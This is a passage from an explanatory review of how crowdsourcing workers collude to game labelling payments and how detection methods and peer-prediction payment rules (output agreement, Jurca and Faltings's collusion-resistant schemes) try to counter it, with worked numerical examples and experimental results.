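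In their example, five workers answer ten questions, and three of them submit identical answers. Those three form a majority on every question, so they agree with the majority vote on all ten, while the other two agree with it on only two. When the shared answers are counted only once, they match the vote on four questions, and each of the other workers matches it on eight. The number of correct labels rises from six out of ten to eight.

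The method measures this as a change in the variance of the workers' agreement scores and removes the duplicates if the change exceeds 0.028, a threshold Chen and colleagues chose by simulation. If several excellent workers give identical answers, removing the duplicates should barely alter the result, so the method keeps them. It would also keep copies of an excellent worker's answers, which do little harm to the labels but still cost the requester money.

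Chen and colleagues tested the method by adding made-up colluders to real data. On a set of bird photos, a majority vote was right 75.9% of the time without colluders. When half the crowd colluded, accuracy fell to 32.4%, and the correction restored it to 75.9%. When 60% colluded, the correction raised accuracy to 72.2%, but at 70% it recovered none of the lost accuracy.

The correction helped majority votes much less on a second task, sorting websites into four age ratings. With half the crowd colluding, it raised accuracy from 53.1% to 53.5%. It helped more when Chen and colleagues combined it with a method that also estimates workers' ability and each task's difficulty, raising accuracy from 34.5% to 63.7%. Each worker had rated only about 12 websites on average. The method also beat the similarity test of KhudaBukhsh and colleagues at finding the added colluders in both data sets, although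 that test was designed for opinions.

*CONAN* (2020) argues that a requester should sometimes keep copied answers, because the worker they were copied from may be very accurate. Suppose one worker is right 90% of the time, two others copy that worker's answers, and two more are each right 60% of the time. Counting all five votes gives 90% accuracy. Dropping the two copies lets the weaker workers outvote the good one, and accuracy falls to 79.2%. But the copies help only because a plain vote counts every worker equally. A vote weighted by accuracy would reach 90% without the copies.

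### How much evidence is enough?

All these methods need people who have answered many of the same questions. Two readers in the review job will agree on ten reviews in a row by chance with probability 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%. But 100 workers who label the same ten reviews form 4,950 pairs, so a requester who compares them all should expect about 21 perfect matches by chance. With 20 reviews, the expected number falls to about 0.1. Perfect agreement is weaker evidence of collusion when workers are more accurate, because two who work independently and are each right 95% of the time will agree on all 20 reviews about 14% of the time.

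Yuan and colleagues deal with small overlaps by shrinking the similarity score of any two workers who share few questions. For *n* shared questions, they multiply the score by

2/(1 + θ⁻ⁿ) − 1,

where θ controls how quickly trust builds up. If θ is 1.3, the multiplier is 0.13 for one shared question, 0.37 for three and 0.86 for ten. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues needed at least 25 products per person to reach 99% accuracy in simulations, so a platform that hands out tasks in tiny, scattered batches makes copying harder to detect. It may also make copying harder to arrange, since friends will less often get the same questions.

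Colluders can hide by adding noise to their answers, but this makes the answers less accurate. In the review job, a copier who wants to match the leader only as often as an independent reader would has to change 42% of the copied answers. The copier is then right just 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, and a few gold questions should expose the poor work. Copying a little from many people hides collusion better, because no single pair of workers looks very similar. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues also expected colluders to add a few wildly different ratings to distort the similarity score.

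Recent work on academic peer review has had similar trouble identifying colluders. *CABAL* (2026) simulates 140 reviewers who bid for the papers they want to review, with 18 or 47 of them rigging their bids in small rings. The detectors it tests pick up traces of the rings but confuse them with innocent shared interests, and none cleanly identifies all the colluders. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) adds artificial rings to review data and compares several ways of combining lists of suspects. Flagging everyone on any list implicated 150 to 200 reviewers even when the ring was small, while flagging only those on every list produced fewer than 15 names however large the ring was. Groups of fewer than ten could also look just as suspicious by chance. Crowd labels differ from bids and reviews, but they present the same choice between accusing too many people and missing most of the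 ring.

More data can't help if everyone colludes, because five workers who all copy one reader give answers that look the same as those of five who never make a mistake. In tests by Chen and colleagues, correction made no difference once the whole crowd belonged to one group.

A smaller group can cause the same difficulty if it always lies. Song and colleagues simulated ten workers, five of whom always gave the wrong answer. The data would fit equally well if the other five were usually wrong, and the method failed because it started by assuming that most workers were honest. They point out that a few gold questions or a trusted expert would show which five were lying.

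### What a false accusation costs

Nearly a third of the people in the ratings data confessed to colluding, which makes the detector's flags look more reliable than they would be where collusion is rarer. The detector flagged six of about 85 people who had not confessed, or 7%. If it performed equally well in a crowd of 1,000 with only 50 colluders, it would catch about 47 of them but also flag about 67 honest people, so most of those flagged would be innocent. The number of honest people flagged would probably be higher, because in a larger crowd each person's answers are more likely to resemble someone else's by chance.

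Some workers accused of collusion may be victims, because one worker can copy another's answers without permission. Jiang and colleagues note that matching answers alone don't make it obvious who copied whom. Their formula can favour one direction of copying when the two workers differ in accuracy, but that is weak evidence for refusing to pay someone.

The standard of proof should therefore depend on what the requester plans to do. Suppose three of the five workers on a set of reviews give suspiciously similar answers, and the requester considers keeping only one of the three workers' answers. If the three did copy, accuracy rises from 70% to 78.4%. If they were honest, the requester loses two good answers per review, and accuracy falls from 83.7% to 78.4%. Dropping the answers therefore improves the labels on average if the chance of copying is above about 39%. That chance is too low to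 justify withholding pay, because an honest worker who labelled all 1,000 reviews would lose $50 after putting in $30 worth of effort, and the rejections could also shut them out of other jobs.

Yuan and colleagues add a further check before punishing workers suspected of collusion. They group workers with similar answers, then test each group with a small number of gold questions. The method clears a group that gets most of them right, and leaves workers who have answered too few questions undecided until there is more evidence. This protects good workers whose answers match because they are correct, but not honest workers who all misread the same instructions, since they would give similar answers and fail the gold questions together.

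A requester can also leave past payments unchanged and select workers more carefully for later tasks. *Brexit Means Brexit* reports discarding the suspect labels, having other workers redo them, and limiting later batches to people with at least 20 labels and at least 50% agreement with the majority. It also notes that many requesters on Mechanical Turk avoided rejecting work because they feared bad reviews from workers, which let careless workers keep high approval rates.

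A requester can replace copied answers without proving that anyone colluded, but doing so is expensive. If three workers shared every answer in the review job, hiring two new independent readers would cost another $100 and bring accuracy back to 83.7%. The requester would have spent $350 on labels that should have cost $250, and the copiers would still have been paid.

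## Why do payments for agreement invite collusion?

A requester who pays for agreement needs only one question and two people to answer it, with no gold questions or long records of which workers give similar answers. But those two people can agree on an answer without looking at the question.

### The ESP game

The best-known early example awarded only points. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes the ESP game, which was designed to collect descriptions of images on the web because computers of the time could not write them. A server paired strangers at random and showed both the same picture. Neither player could see what the other typed. Once both had typed the same word, they scored points and moved on, with a large bonus for agreeing on 15 pictures in two and a half minutes. The rules did not require players to describe the picture, but it was the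 only thing they had in common, so they typed words for what was in it. In four months of 2003, 13,630 people produced about 1.27 million labels for 293,760 images.

Researchers call this kind of rule, which rewards only a match, output agreement.

Von Ahn and Dabbish foresaw that someone could post a message on a popular website telling everyone to type "a" for every picture, and any two players who had read it would agree at once. They planned to watch for a sudden drop in the time pairs took to agree. They could then match players with recordings of earlier games, in which nobody had typed "a". They also suggested banning a word for the rest of a session once a pair had used it, and accepting a label only after several pairs had agreed on it. The recordings are the strongest of these defences because they bring in answers from people outside the colluding group, but a requester with a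 new set of tasks has none.

The game was also harder to rig than most crowd work. Players could type thousands of different words, so two who hadn't seen the post would almost never both type "a". A worker labelling a product review has only two answers to choose from, so a group can settle on the same one much more easily.

Even honest players have a reason to hold back what they know. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules, gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but should type "lynx" because the partner will probably type that. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic similarly argue in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that the game encouraged obvious labels, which a language model could often have worked out from the labels a picture already had.

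### How one person's experience predicts another's

Output agreement does worst when one answer is much more common than the other. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If she earns money only for matching the next buyer's report, she expects to earn more by falsely reporting a good experience.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed the first peer prediction rule to solve this problem. In its example, half of all products are high quality and satisfy 85% of buyers, while the rest are low quality and satisfy 45%. Before trying a product, a buyer expects the next person to like it with probability 0.65. A good experience suggests that the product is high quality and raises this probability to 0.71, while a bad one lowers it to 0.54. An unhappy buyer still thinks the next buyer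 will probably be happy, but she is less sure than before, and the payment rule can use that change.

Buyers only have to say "good" or "bad". The requester turns each report into a forecast of another buyer's report, known as the reference report. "Good" becomes a forecast that the reference report has a 71% chance of being "good", and "bad" becomes a forecast of 54%. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the other buyer actually reported:

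| | Other buyer says "good" | Other buyer says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer says "good" | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Buyer says "bad" | −0.62 | −0.77 |

The requester can make every score positive by adding the same amount to each, which doesn't change which report is better. If the other buyer is honest, an unhappy buyer loses 0.69 points on average by saying "bad" and 0.75 by saying "good". Honesty is now the best choice for both unhappy and happy buyers, so honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium.

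But two buyers who always say "good" lose only 0.34 points each, whatever the product's quality, while two honest buyers lose an average of 0.63 each. So although each buyer has a reason to be honest if the others are, they can all do better by agreeing to say "good" every time.

The requester also has to know how common good products are and how often good and bad products satisfy buyers, and the buyers have to share those beliefs. Lehmann thinks this is unlikely in most real applications.

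### The plumber

Jurca and Faltings show how much a group can gain using a rule simple enough to work out by hand. Alice hires a plumber called Bob. A good plumber satisfies a customer with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.15. Bob is good with probability 0.8, so Alice expects to be satisfied with probability

0.8(0.9) + 0.2(0.15) = 0.75.

If Bob does good work, the probability that he is a good plumber rises to 0.72/0.75 = 0.96. The probability that another customer will be satisfied is then

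0.96(0.9) + 0.04(0.15) = 0.87.

If he does bad work, the probability that he is good falls to 0.08/0.25 = 0.32, and the probability that another customer will be satisfied is

0.32(0.9) + 0.68(0.15) = 0.39.

A website asks Alice for a report and compares it with one other customer's. It pays *a* dollars if both say "good", *b* if both say "bad", and nothing if they differ. The designer wants honesty to earn Alice $1 more than lying, whatever her experience was, provided the other customer is honest. That gives two equations:

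0.87*a* − 0.13*b* = 1
0.61*b* − 0.39*a* = 1.

The solution is *a* = $1.54 and *b* = $2.62. Matching negative reports pay more because they are rarer. Alice can then expect to earn:

| Alice's experience | If she says "good" | If she says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad | $0.60 | $1.60 |

A customer of Bob's has a good experience three times out of four, so she earns about $1.41 on average by reporting honestly. If all of Bob's customers always say "good", each gets $1.54. If they all always say "bad", each gets $2.62, nearly twice the honest amount, and Bob's reputation is ruined however well he works. Either plan is a Nash equilibrium, because a customer who deviates alone gets nothing.

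The plan can also spread from a minority. Suppose some customers always say "bad" and the rest are honest. Once the first group makes up more than about 28% of the other customers, even a satisfied customer who knows about it will earn more by saying "bad". If the group always says "good" instead, the threshold for a dissatisfied customer is about 39%.

### Why changing the prices doesn't help

A designer might hope to fix this with better prices, but Jurca and Faltings show that no prices will do it as long as pay depends on a single reference report. The argument is short. A good experience makes a "good" reference report more likely. Payments can therefore favour honesty after both good and bad experiences only if, whatever the reference report is, matching it pays at least as much as contradicting it. An honest worker can never get more than the payment for a match, so her average pay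 is at most

(chance the reference is "good") × *a* + (chance it is "bad") × *b*.

This is a weighted average of the two matching payments, and an average can't exceed the larger of the two. A group can collect that larger payment every time by always giving the same answer.

In the plumber example, the ceiling on honest pay is $1.81. Honest customers earn less than that because their experiences differ about 20% of the time, and the rule pays them nothing when their reports disagree. Yet these disagreements are part of what makes their reports informative, since each customer has judged the work separately.

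### Why effort makes the problem worse

Unlike Alice, a crowd worker has to make an effort before having anything to report, and always giving the same answer also avoids that effort.

Liu and Chen (2016), in *Learning to Incentivize*, work out how much a match must pay before workers will make the effort. If effort costs *c*, and a worker is right with probability *P*ₕ after making it and *P*ₗ otherwise, the smallest payment that works is

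*c* / [(2*P*ₕ − 1)(*P*ₕ − *P*ₗ)].

In the review job, this gives a payment of 37.5 cents, at which readers and guessers both net 18.75 cents a review. Colluders who always answer "positive" match every time and net the full 37.5 cents. At the lowest payment that makes reading worthwhile, colluders therefore net twice as much as honest workers.

Raising the payment widens the gap between colluders and honest readers. For a payment of *p* cents, colluders clear *p* and honest readers clear 0.58*p* − 3, so colluding clears an extra 0.42*p* + 3 cents a review. Harder tasks also widen the gap because honest readers agree less often. If they were right only 60% of the time, the smallest workable payment would be $1.50 a match, and colluders would clear 75 cents more than honest readers on every review.

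If everyone answers "positive" at 40 cents a match, the review job costs $2,000 instead of about $1,160, and half the labels are wrong.

Miller and colleagues recognised that workers might collude and suggested several defences. A requester could wait until everyone has answered and then choose each worker's reference report at random. This would stop two friends from arranging to match each other, but if all five workers say "positive", any choice produces a match. The requester could also make workers fund one another's scores, so that the total is always zero. The group could then no longer raise its joint pay by agreeing, but its members would still save 3 cents each by not reading. The requester would also have to collect money from honest workers who had bad luck, or take a deposit from everyone in advance. Finally, the requester could look for suspicious patterns and send an outside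 expert to check, but would then still have to pay someone to find the correct answer.

### The Trick or Treat experiment

A group still has to agree on an answer, which should be hard if its members can't talk. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this in an online game. Its main experiment had 1,988 players, all Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had passed a quiz on the rules.

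In the game's Halloween story, a group of children visits a house each round. The house is equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the sweets are M&M's, or type B, where 70% are. The rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly gets one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays each child according to what the whole group said. A player who got M&M's should expect another player to have M&M's with probability 0.59, while a player who got gummy bears should put that probability at 0.34.

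Players stayed in the same group throughout and could not send messages, but after each round they saw a summary of what the others had claimed. They earned $1 for taking part plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round, which could be anything from 10 cents to $1.50. Gao and colleagues tried four peer prediction rules, and a flat payment for comparison:

| Payment rule | Players and rounds | Average reward if all are honest | Actual average reward | Where games ended up |
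|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 if two reports of M&M's match, $1.20 for gummy bears, 10 or 30 cents for a mismatch | 3 players, 20 rounds | $0.91 | $1.13 | 46% all "M&M's"; at most 5% honest |
| $1.50 for any match, 10 cents for a mismatch | 3 players, 20 rounds | $0.98 | $1.05 | 36% all "gummy bears"; under 4% honest |
| $1.50 for matching exactly two of the three others | 4 players, 20 rounds | $0.90 | $0.87 | Under 5% a fixed three-to-one split; 11% random answers; none honest |
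| As little as 15 cents each if all four agree | 4 players, 30 rounds | $0.50 | $0.57 | Under 2% all "M&M's"; none honest |
| Flat 90 cents | 1 player, 20 rounds | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two-thirds of players honest throughout |

The researchers couldn't see players' intentions, so they used a statistical model to infer each person's strategy from the sweets they received and the claims they made. A simpler count gave almost the same results.

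Under the first rule, a third of the players said "M&M's" from start to finish and another third switched to it along the way. A player whose two partners always said "M&M's" would average 84 cents a round by telling the truth and $1.50 by saying it too.

The second rule paid the same for either match, which Gao and colleagues hoped would make it harder for players to coordinate on one answer. More players did start out honest, but many groups then switched to answering "gummy bears", which were slightly more common. In the exit survey, players said they had done this deliberately.

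The last two peer prediction rules compared each player with all three of the others, so that unanimity was either unstable or poorly paid. Both rules largely stopped groups from settling on one answer, but no game settled on honesty. Under the fourth rule, honest groups would have earned 50 cents a round and unanimous groups 15 cents, yet only 16% of players were honest throughout. By the end, 26% were always saying "M&M's".

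Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes about as much effort as scheming. Their players already knew which sweet they had, so telling the truth took no effort. In the review job, by contrast, flat pay favours guessing, and few requesters could rely on two-thirds of workers to read anyway.

The players on flat pay also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so the comparison changed more than the payment rule. The tutorial told everyone that they could claim either sweet, whereas workers on real tasks are told to give the right answer. The experiment is strong evidence that people can find a better-paid lie without talking, but much weaker evidence that flat pay produces better labels.

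### Would strangers simply tell the truth?

Groups in the experiment spent 20 or 30 rounds together, so members could use each round's claims to predict what the others would do next. A worker who labels a review once, alongside four strangers whose answers stay hidden, has no such information. According to Gao and colleagues, Miller's team expected honesty to be the natural choice for people who have little contact or dislike lying. Economists call such a choice a focal point, an option people pick because they expect everyone else to find it obvious.

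This is a reasonable reply, and the ESP game supports it. Waggoner and Chen, in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, call it a paradox that such simple games have worked so well without the assumptions the theory requires. *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms* (2020) offers some laboratory evidence. It tests a method in which people try to match one another's judgments of how someone ought to behave, and adds other conspicuous ways to match. The method still measured people's real views as long as there was a clear norm. By the same logic, honesty should come most easily to workers when the right label is plain, and less easily when a review is ambiguous, which is when a requester most needs independent readings.

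Peer prediction has done better in some other tests. Garcin and Faltings (2014), in *Swissnoise*, ran public online polls and found that peer prediction could perform about as well as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) also cites a 2014 study in which uninformative equilibria did not appear to be a problem.

Lehmann describes a larger trial from 2021, in which Ezra Karger and colleagues gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people. Some participants earned more the closer their predictions came to those of a separate team of expert forecasters. This group was significantly more accurate than people on flat pay, and about as accurate as people paid according to the real outcomes. But the participants had no influence over the experts, who were paid for accuracy. Participants who agreed to give the same answer every time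 would have gained nothing, so the trial provides little evidence about collusion among workers who are scored against each other.

Other experiments told people that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the payment rule. In one, people asked what share of their earnings they would hypothetically give to charity said 77%, while those who also received this assurance said 47%. People who actually had to donate gave 44%. Lehmann finds that such assurances work quite reliably, but points out that they test whether people believe the researcher, not whether the rule works. The assurance is also untrue if the other participants are colluding. Lehmann judges the evidence for these payment rules too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet.

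Honesty may well be the obvious choice for a stranger who does one task and never thinks about how the pay works. Regular workers have more reason to work out how to exploit the pay rule, and only one of them has to do so. If that worker posted "always answer positive" on a forum, everyone who saw the post would have a new obvious choice that pays better than doing the work.

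## Can a payment rule for a single question make lying together unprofitable?

When a rule compares each report with only one other, no choice of payments can stop collusion. A rule that compares each report with three others can pay different amounts for full and near agreement. This helps because honest people often fall just short of full agreement. In the plumber example, four honest customers split three to one 31% of the time, while four people following the same script never do. Jurca and Faltings first worked out what a rule would have to pay to exploit this difference in 2007, and extended the analysis in 2009.

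### How to compute the payments

Let τ(*r*, *n*) be the payment for report *r* when *n* of the other customers say "good". With four customers, *n* runs from 0 to 3, so the designer has eight payments to choose. Jurca and Faltings choose them by linear programming, a standard method for finding the numbers that satisfy a list of conditions at the lowest cost. The method applies when the cost and the conditions involve only sums and fixed multiples of those numbers.

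The cost to minimise is the average payment for an honest report:

Pr(good) × Σ P(*n* | good) τ(good, *n*) + Pr(bad) × Σ P(*n* | bad) τ(bad, *n*).

P(*n* | good) is the probability that *n* of the others say "good", given that this customer had a good experience and the others are honest. Each sum runs over all values of *n*. Two conditions make honesty the best choice when the others are honest:

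Σ P(*n* | good) [τ(good, *n*) − τ(bad, *n*)] ≥ Λ
Σ P(*n* | bad) [τ(bad, *n*) − τ(good, *n*)] ≥ Λ.

Λ is the margin by which honesty must beat lying, which is $1 in the example. No payment can be negative. For Bob the plumber, the probabilities are:

| Customer's own experience | No others say "good" | One does | Two do | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.418 | 0.230 | 0.117 | 0.236 |
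| Good | 0.026 | 0.039 | 0.236 | 0.700 |

With only these conditions, the cheapest rule pays only when all four customers give the same report. A bad experience makes it 16 times as likely that all three others will say "bad", but only 6 times as likely that exactly two of them will. A dollar offered for unanimity therefore creates a larger gap between what honest customers and liars can expect to earn. The rule pays $3.27 when all four say "bad" and $1.55 when all four say "good", and an honest report costs $1.15 on average. But customers who agree to say "bad" every time get $3.27 each.

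### Two ways to block a common script

The stricter approach is to make sure that no common script is a Nash equilibrium. If everyone else says "good", saying "bad" must pay more, and vice versa:

τ(bad, 3) > τ(good, 3)
τ(good, 0) > τ(bad, 0).

The designer also has to deal with a third script, in which all customers say "good" after a bad experience and "bad" after a good one. The payment rule must let at least one kind of customer gain by telling the truth while the others follow the script.

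The resulting rule pays mainly when exactly three of the four customers agree. A "bad" report earns $12.37 if exactly one other customer says "good", and a "good" report earns $6.29 if exactly two others say "good". A customer who disagrees with all three others gets a token amount, such as a cent. Honest reporting is then the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy.

The $6.29 payment satisfies the honesty condition. A customer who had a good experience expects 0.236 × $6.29 = $1.48 for saying "good" and 0.039 × $12.37 = $0.48 for saying "bad", which gives the required margin of $1. After a bad experience, the honest answer pays $2.11 more than the dishonest one, which exceeds the required margin because the payments must also break the swapping script. Without that second requirement, payments of $7.11 and $5.42 would be enough, and the average cost would fall from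 $1.82 to $1.37.

The extra 46 cents protects against a plan that saves nobody any effort. Suitable payments don't exist when the two answers are perfectly symmetrical, although Jurca and Faltings say they exist for any set of probabilities. In the review job, half the reviews are positive and readers misread both kinds equally often, so swapped labels have the same statistics as honest ones. No rule based on the labels alone can pay more for honest labels than for swapped ones. A few gold questions would expose the swap immediately.

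The cheaper approach allows lying equilibria but makes them pay less than honesty. The designer caps the payment for unanimity just below what honest customers earn on average. Jurca and Faltings's linear program then gives an average cost of about $1.30, because the designer can again put money on the unanimous outcomes, which distinguish honest customers well. This rule also leaves swapping tempting. Customers who all swapped would average $1.69. Their plan is unstable only because an unhappy customer would gain a fraction of a cent by telling the truth, and four friends could probably resist that.

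The table gives the payments under each rule and under a fourth rule designed for the case where only two of the four customers might collude.

| Rule | "Bad" earns, if 0, 1, 2 or 3 others say "good" | "Good" earns, if 0, 1, 2 or 3 others say "good" | Average cost of an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | $3.27, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, $1.55 | $1.15 |
| All but one | 0, $12.37, 0, token | token, 0, $6.29, 0 | $1.82 |
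| Capped | $1.30, $4.52, 0, 0 | 0, 0, $1.26, $1.30 | $1.30 |
| Pair-proof | $1.58, $3.58, 0, 0 | 0, 0, $2.20, $0.94 | $1.25 |

A payment rule needs at least four reports to rule out every common script. For honesty to pay, "bad" must be the better answer at some number of "good" reports from the others, and "good" must be the better answer at some higher number. The lower number can't be zero, because "bad" would then pay best when everyone else says "bad", and "always bad" would survive. For the same reason, "always good" would survive if the higher number included all the other reports. Two different numbers fit between those limits only if there are at least three other people.

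### What different groups can still earn

The payments imply very different earnings for different groups:

| Plan | Unanimity | All but one | Capped | Pair-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four honest | $1.15 | $1.82 | $1.30 | $1.25 |
| All four say "bad" | $3.27 | 0 | just under $1.30 | $1.58 |
| Three say "bad" and one says "good", by arrangement (average) | 0 | $9.28 | $3.39 | $2.68 |
| Three say "bad", the fourth is honest (each colluder) | $0.82 | $9.28 | $3.72 | $3.08 |
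| Two say "bad", the others are honest (each colluder) | $0.50 | $2.41 | $1.08 | $0.94 |

The all-but-one rule pays nothing to a group whose members all follow the same script, but it pays very well if they can assign different roles. If three customers always say "bad" and the fourth always says "good", the three get $12.37 each and the fourth gets the token cent. Nobody gains by switching alone, so the plan is an equilibrium. Two of the rules in the Trick or Treat experiment had a similar shape, and neither led players to report honestly.

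Better payments can't remove this kind of equilibrium altogether. Jurca and Faltings prove that whenever everyone can agree on roles in advance, some lying plan is stable. Suppose "good" is the better answer when *k* of the others report "good", and that *k* + 1 people always say "good" while the rest always say "bad". Each person who says "good" has *k* others doing the same, and so has no reason to switch. If the plan is unstable, someone who says "bad" would rather say "good". Once that person switches, the same argument applies to the new split. The process ends either at a stable split or with everyone saying "good", which is then stable.

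The designer can still try to make every stable lie pay badly. With four reports, it is enough to pay the token cent for unanimity instead of lone dissent. In the three-to-one plan, the dissenter now gets nothing and would earn a cent by joining the others. The only stable plans left are honesty and the two in which everyone gives the same answer for a cent each. Honesty is then Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other equilibrium would make some people better off without making anyone worse off.

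In theory this solves the problem, but only if the dissenter would break up a $37 scheme for a cent. Customers who report once and never meet again might do that, but workers who label 1,000 reviews together can take turns dissenting and share the proceeds fairly without side payments.

If all four can also pay one another, no rule works, because only the group's total matters. Under the capped rule, three "bad" reports and one "good" report earn the group $13.56, compared with $5.20 for four honest reports.

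Conferring after the work also defeats every rule of this kind. Suppose Alice learns that exactly one of the other three will say "good". Under the capped rule, she gets $4.52 for saying "bad" and nothing for saying "good", however well or badly Bob worked on her pipes.

### When some people stay honest

An honest outsider can help colluders, although honest reports should also make collusion easier to resist because they carry real information, even if the requester can't tell which ones they are. Jurca and Faltings state that the all-but-one payments, with the token cent on unanimity, leave honesty as the only equilibrium for three colluders when the fourth customer is honest, but the payments contradict this claim.

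Suppose the three always say "bad". Three times out of four, the honest customer has a good experience and says so, which supplies the one dissenting report that the rule rewards. Each colluder then gets $12.37. A colluder who switched to "good" would get nothing, so the plan is stable, and it pays about five times as much as honesty. The proof doesn't cover this plan because it applies only to plans in which all four customers are doing what pays them best, and the honest customer here reports honestly even though that doesn't pay best.

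A designer who expects workers outside the colluding group to report honestly can add that assumption to the linear program. Jurca and Faltings do this for groups whose members all follow the same strategy, and they found payments that worked in every simulation. They conjecture that such payments always exist but have no proof.

They also test a stronger standard, in which honesty is a dominant strategy for the colluders. Each colluder's best choice is then to be honest whatever the other colluders say, as long as the outsiders are honest. The pair-proof rule meets this standard when two of the four customers collude, at an average cost of only $1.25. If Alice has a good experience, she expects $1 more for saying "good" than for saying "bad", whatever her partner says. She expects $1.72 rather than $0.72 if her partner says "bad", and $1.14 rather than $0.14 if her partner says "good".

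No payment rule for a single question can make lying together unprofitable once more than half the customers collude. Suppose Alice is one of three colluders and the fourth customer is honest. If both her partners say "bad", the other three customers give one "good" report when the honest customer says "good" and none otherwise. To make Alice report honestly, the rule must therefore favour "good" when the count is 1. If one partner says "good" instead, the count is 1 when the honest customer says "bad", so the rule must favour "bad" at the same count. It can't do both, because the payment depends on how many of the others said "good", not on which of them did.

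### One owner, many accounts

Surprisingly, one honest report can be enough against a person who controls all the other accounts. This result uses a different standard, under which individual accounts may lie as long as the owner earns the most by submitting the right number of "good" reports overall.

Suppose the owner has five of six accounts and has had five separate experiences with Bob. The more good experiences the owner has had, the more likely the sixth customer is to be satisfied. Jurca and Faltings treat the number of "good" reports from the owner as a forecast of the sixth report, and set the payments so that the owner's total pay is the score for that forecast. They use the same kind of scoring as the first peer prediction rule, under which an accurate forecast earns the most on average, so the owner does best by reporting the true number of good experiences.

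This protection can be extremely expensive. If one person owns three of the six accounts, an honest report costs about $4.95 on average. If one person owns five, some single payments exceed $1,000, and the average is about $245, more than 200 times the cost of the unanimity rule. (The published payments for five accounts have lost several decimal points and would reward lying as printed. These figures restore them, after which the payments satisfy the conditions up to rounding.)

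The assumption of five separate experiences also fits crowd work badly, because someone who labels a review from five accounts normally reads it once, if at all. An owner who had hired Bob once and been satisfied would expect about $1,173 in total for three "good" reports and two "bad", but only about $1,124 for five "good", so the rule would pay the owner to make up a disagreement.

### How much resistance is affordable?

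Jurca and Faltings generated 5,000 random problems to find out how the cost rises with the number of colluders. Each problem had between 2 and 20 types of product, and each type had a randomly chosen chance of satisfying a buyer. For groups of 5 to 25 people, they computed the cheapest payments that made honesty dominant for the colluders, and compared their cost with that of a rule that ignored collusion.

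Resisting collusion cost almost nothing on average as long as fewer than a third of the people colluded. Beyond that, the cost rose exponentially, and Jurca and Faltings consider most such rules impractical. Payments that resisted the largest possible group, about half the people, existed for 99.98% of problems with 5 reports and 96.3% with 25. The plumber example is an easy case because resisting collusion by half the customers adds only 10 cents to the cost of an honest report.

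Resisting a single owner of many accounts cost more for the same share of the reports, and the cost rose exponentially once that share passed one half. In a further 100 problems, the weaker standards of making honesty the only equilibrium, or just the best-paid one, cost less than making it dominant and could cover larger groups. But the number of possible plans grows so quickly that the software couldn't handle more than 15 reports.

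Ordinary peer prediction already resists collusion by small groups in a large crowd. In *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, Han, Tao and colleagues (2025) calculate exactly how large a group must be before its members can profit by lying. In their example, 100 workers each see a "high" or "low" signal, and "high" comes up two-thirds of the time. A worker who sees "high" believes another worker will also see "high" with probability 0.8, and one who sees "low" believes another will also see "low" with probability 0.6. The rule scores each worker's report as a forecast of every other worker's report and averages the scores.

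Colluders who always say "high" gain when they meet each other but lose when they meet honest workers. A worker who saw "low" loses 0.32 points on average by saying "high" to an honest worker. A "high" report scores 1.2 points more against another "high" than against a "low". The largest group that can't gain by lying is

⌊(100 − 1) × 0.32/1.2⌋ + 1 = 27,

where the brackets mean rounding down. A group of 40 would raise each member's average score from 0.627 to 0.682.

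The 40 members might still reconsider. A member who actually saw "low" would expect 0.484 points under the plan, but 0.52 if everyone were honest. Han and colleagues find that the plan needs 45 members if people join only when they expect to gain from it whatever they see. Changing the scoring formula raised the first threshold by only one person.

The fraction matters less in crowd work because each item gets few answers. With five workers instead of 100, the same formula gives a safe group size of two. Three friends working on the same item can therefore profit from lying together, even if they are a tiny part of the platform's workforce.

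### Do the assumptions fit crowd work?

Like the first peer prediction rule, these rules work only if customers share the designer's estimates of quality. Even a modest disagreement can make lying more profitable than telling the truth. Suppose customers think Bob is 95% likely to be a good plumber, while the designer still assumes 80%. Under the capped rule, an unhappy customer expects 89 cents for saying "good" and 79 cents for telling the truth. Jurca and Faltings report that rules without collusion resistance can tolerate small private differences in belief, but that the method doesn't easily extend to rules that resist collusion.

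They argue that the assumption is reasonable for some tasks on Mechanical Turk. Most people would accept that about 98% of workers can spot a human face in a decent photograph. But a requester needs the probabilities for the particular batch, including how many of the photographs contain faces. To get them, the requester usually needs some answers that have already been checked.

The rules also assume only two possible answers. With two answers there are four fixed strategies, so the designer has to block three shared lying strategies. With five answers, as in a star rating, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 strategies, and nearly all of them involve lying. The number of honesty conditions rises from 2 to 20. Jurca and Faltings describe how to write down the larger problem but leave finding a fast solution to future work. They also leave out strategies that involve chance, such as answering "good" on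 the toss of a coin, because the conditions needed to block those are not linear.

The most serious mismatch is that the rules don't account for the effort of doing the task. Under the capped rule, four people who always give the same answer earn almost exactly as much as four honest ones, so colluding is more worthwhile if looking at the question takes any effort.

The obvious fix is to pay less for unanimous agreement than honest workers have left after accounting for their effort. In the review job, suppose a label earns 37.5 cents if exactly three of the other four workers agree with it, 10.4 cents if all four do, and nothing otherwise. An honest reader earns 13.4 cents on average and is left with just over 10.4 cents after accounting for the effort of reading, slightly more than a lone guesser or a member of a unanimous group would get. The whole job costs about $670, compared with $1,160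 for paying 40 cents whenever two workers match.

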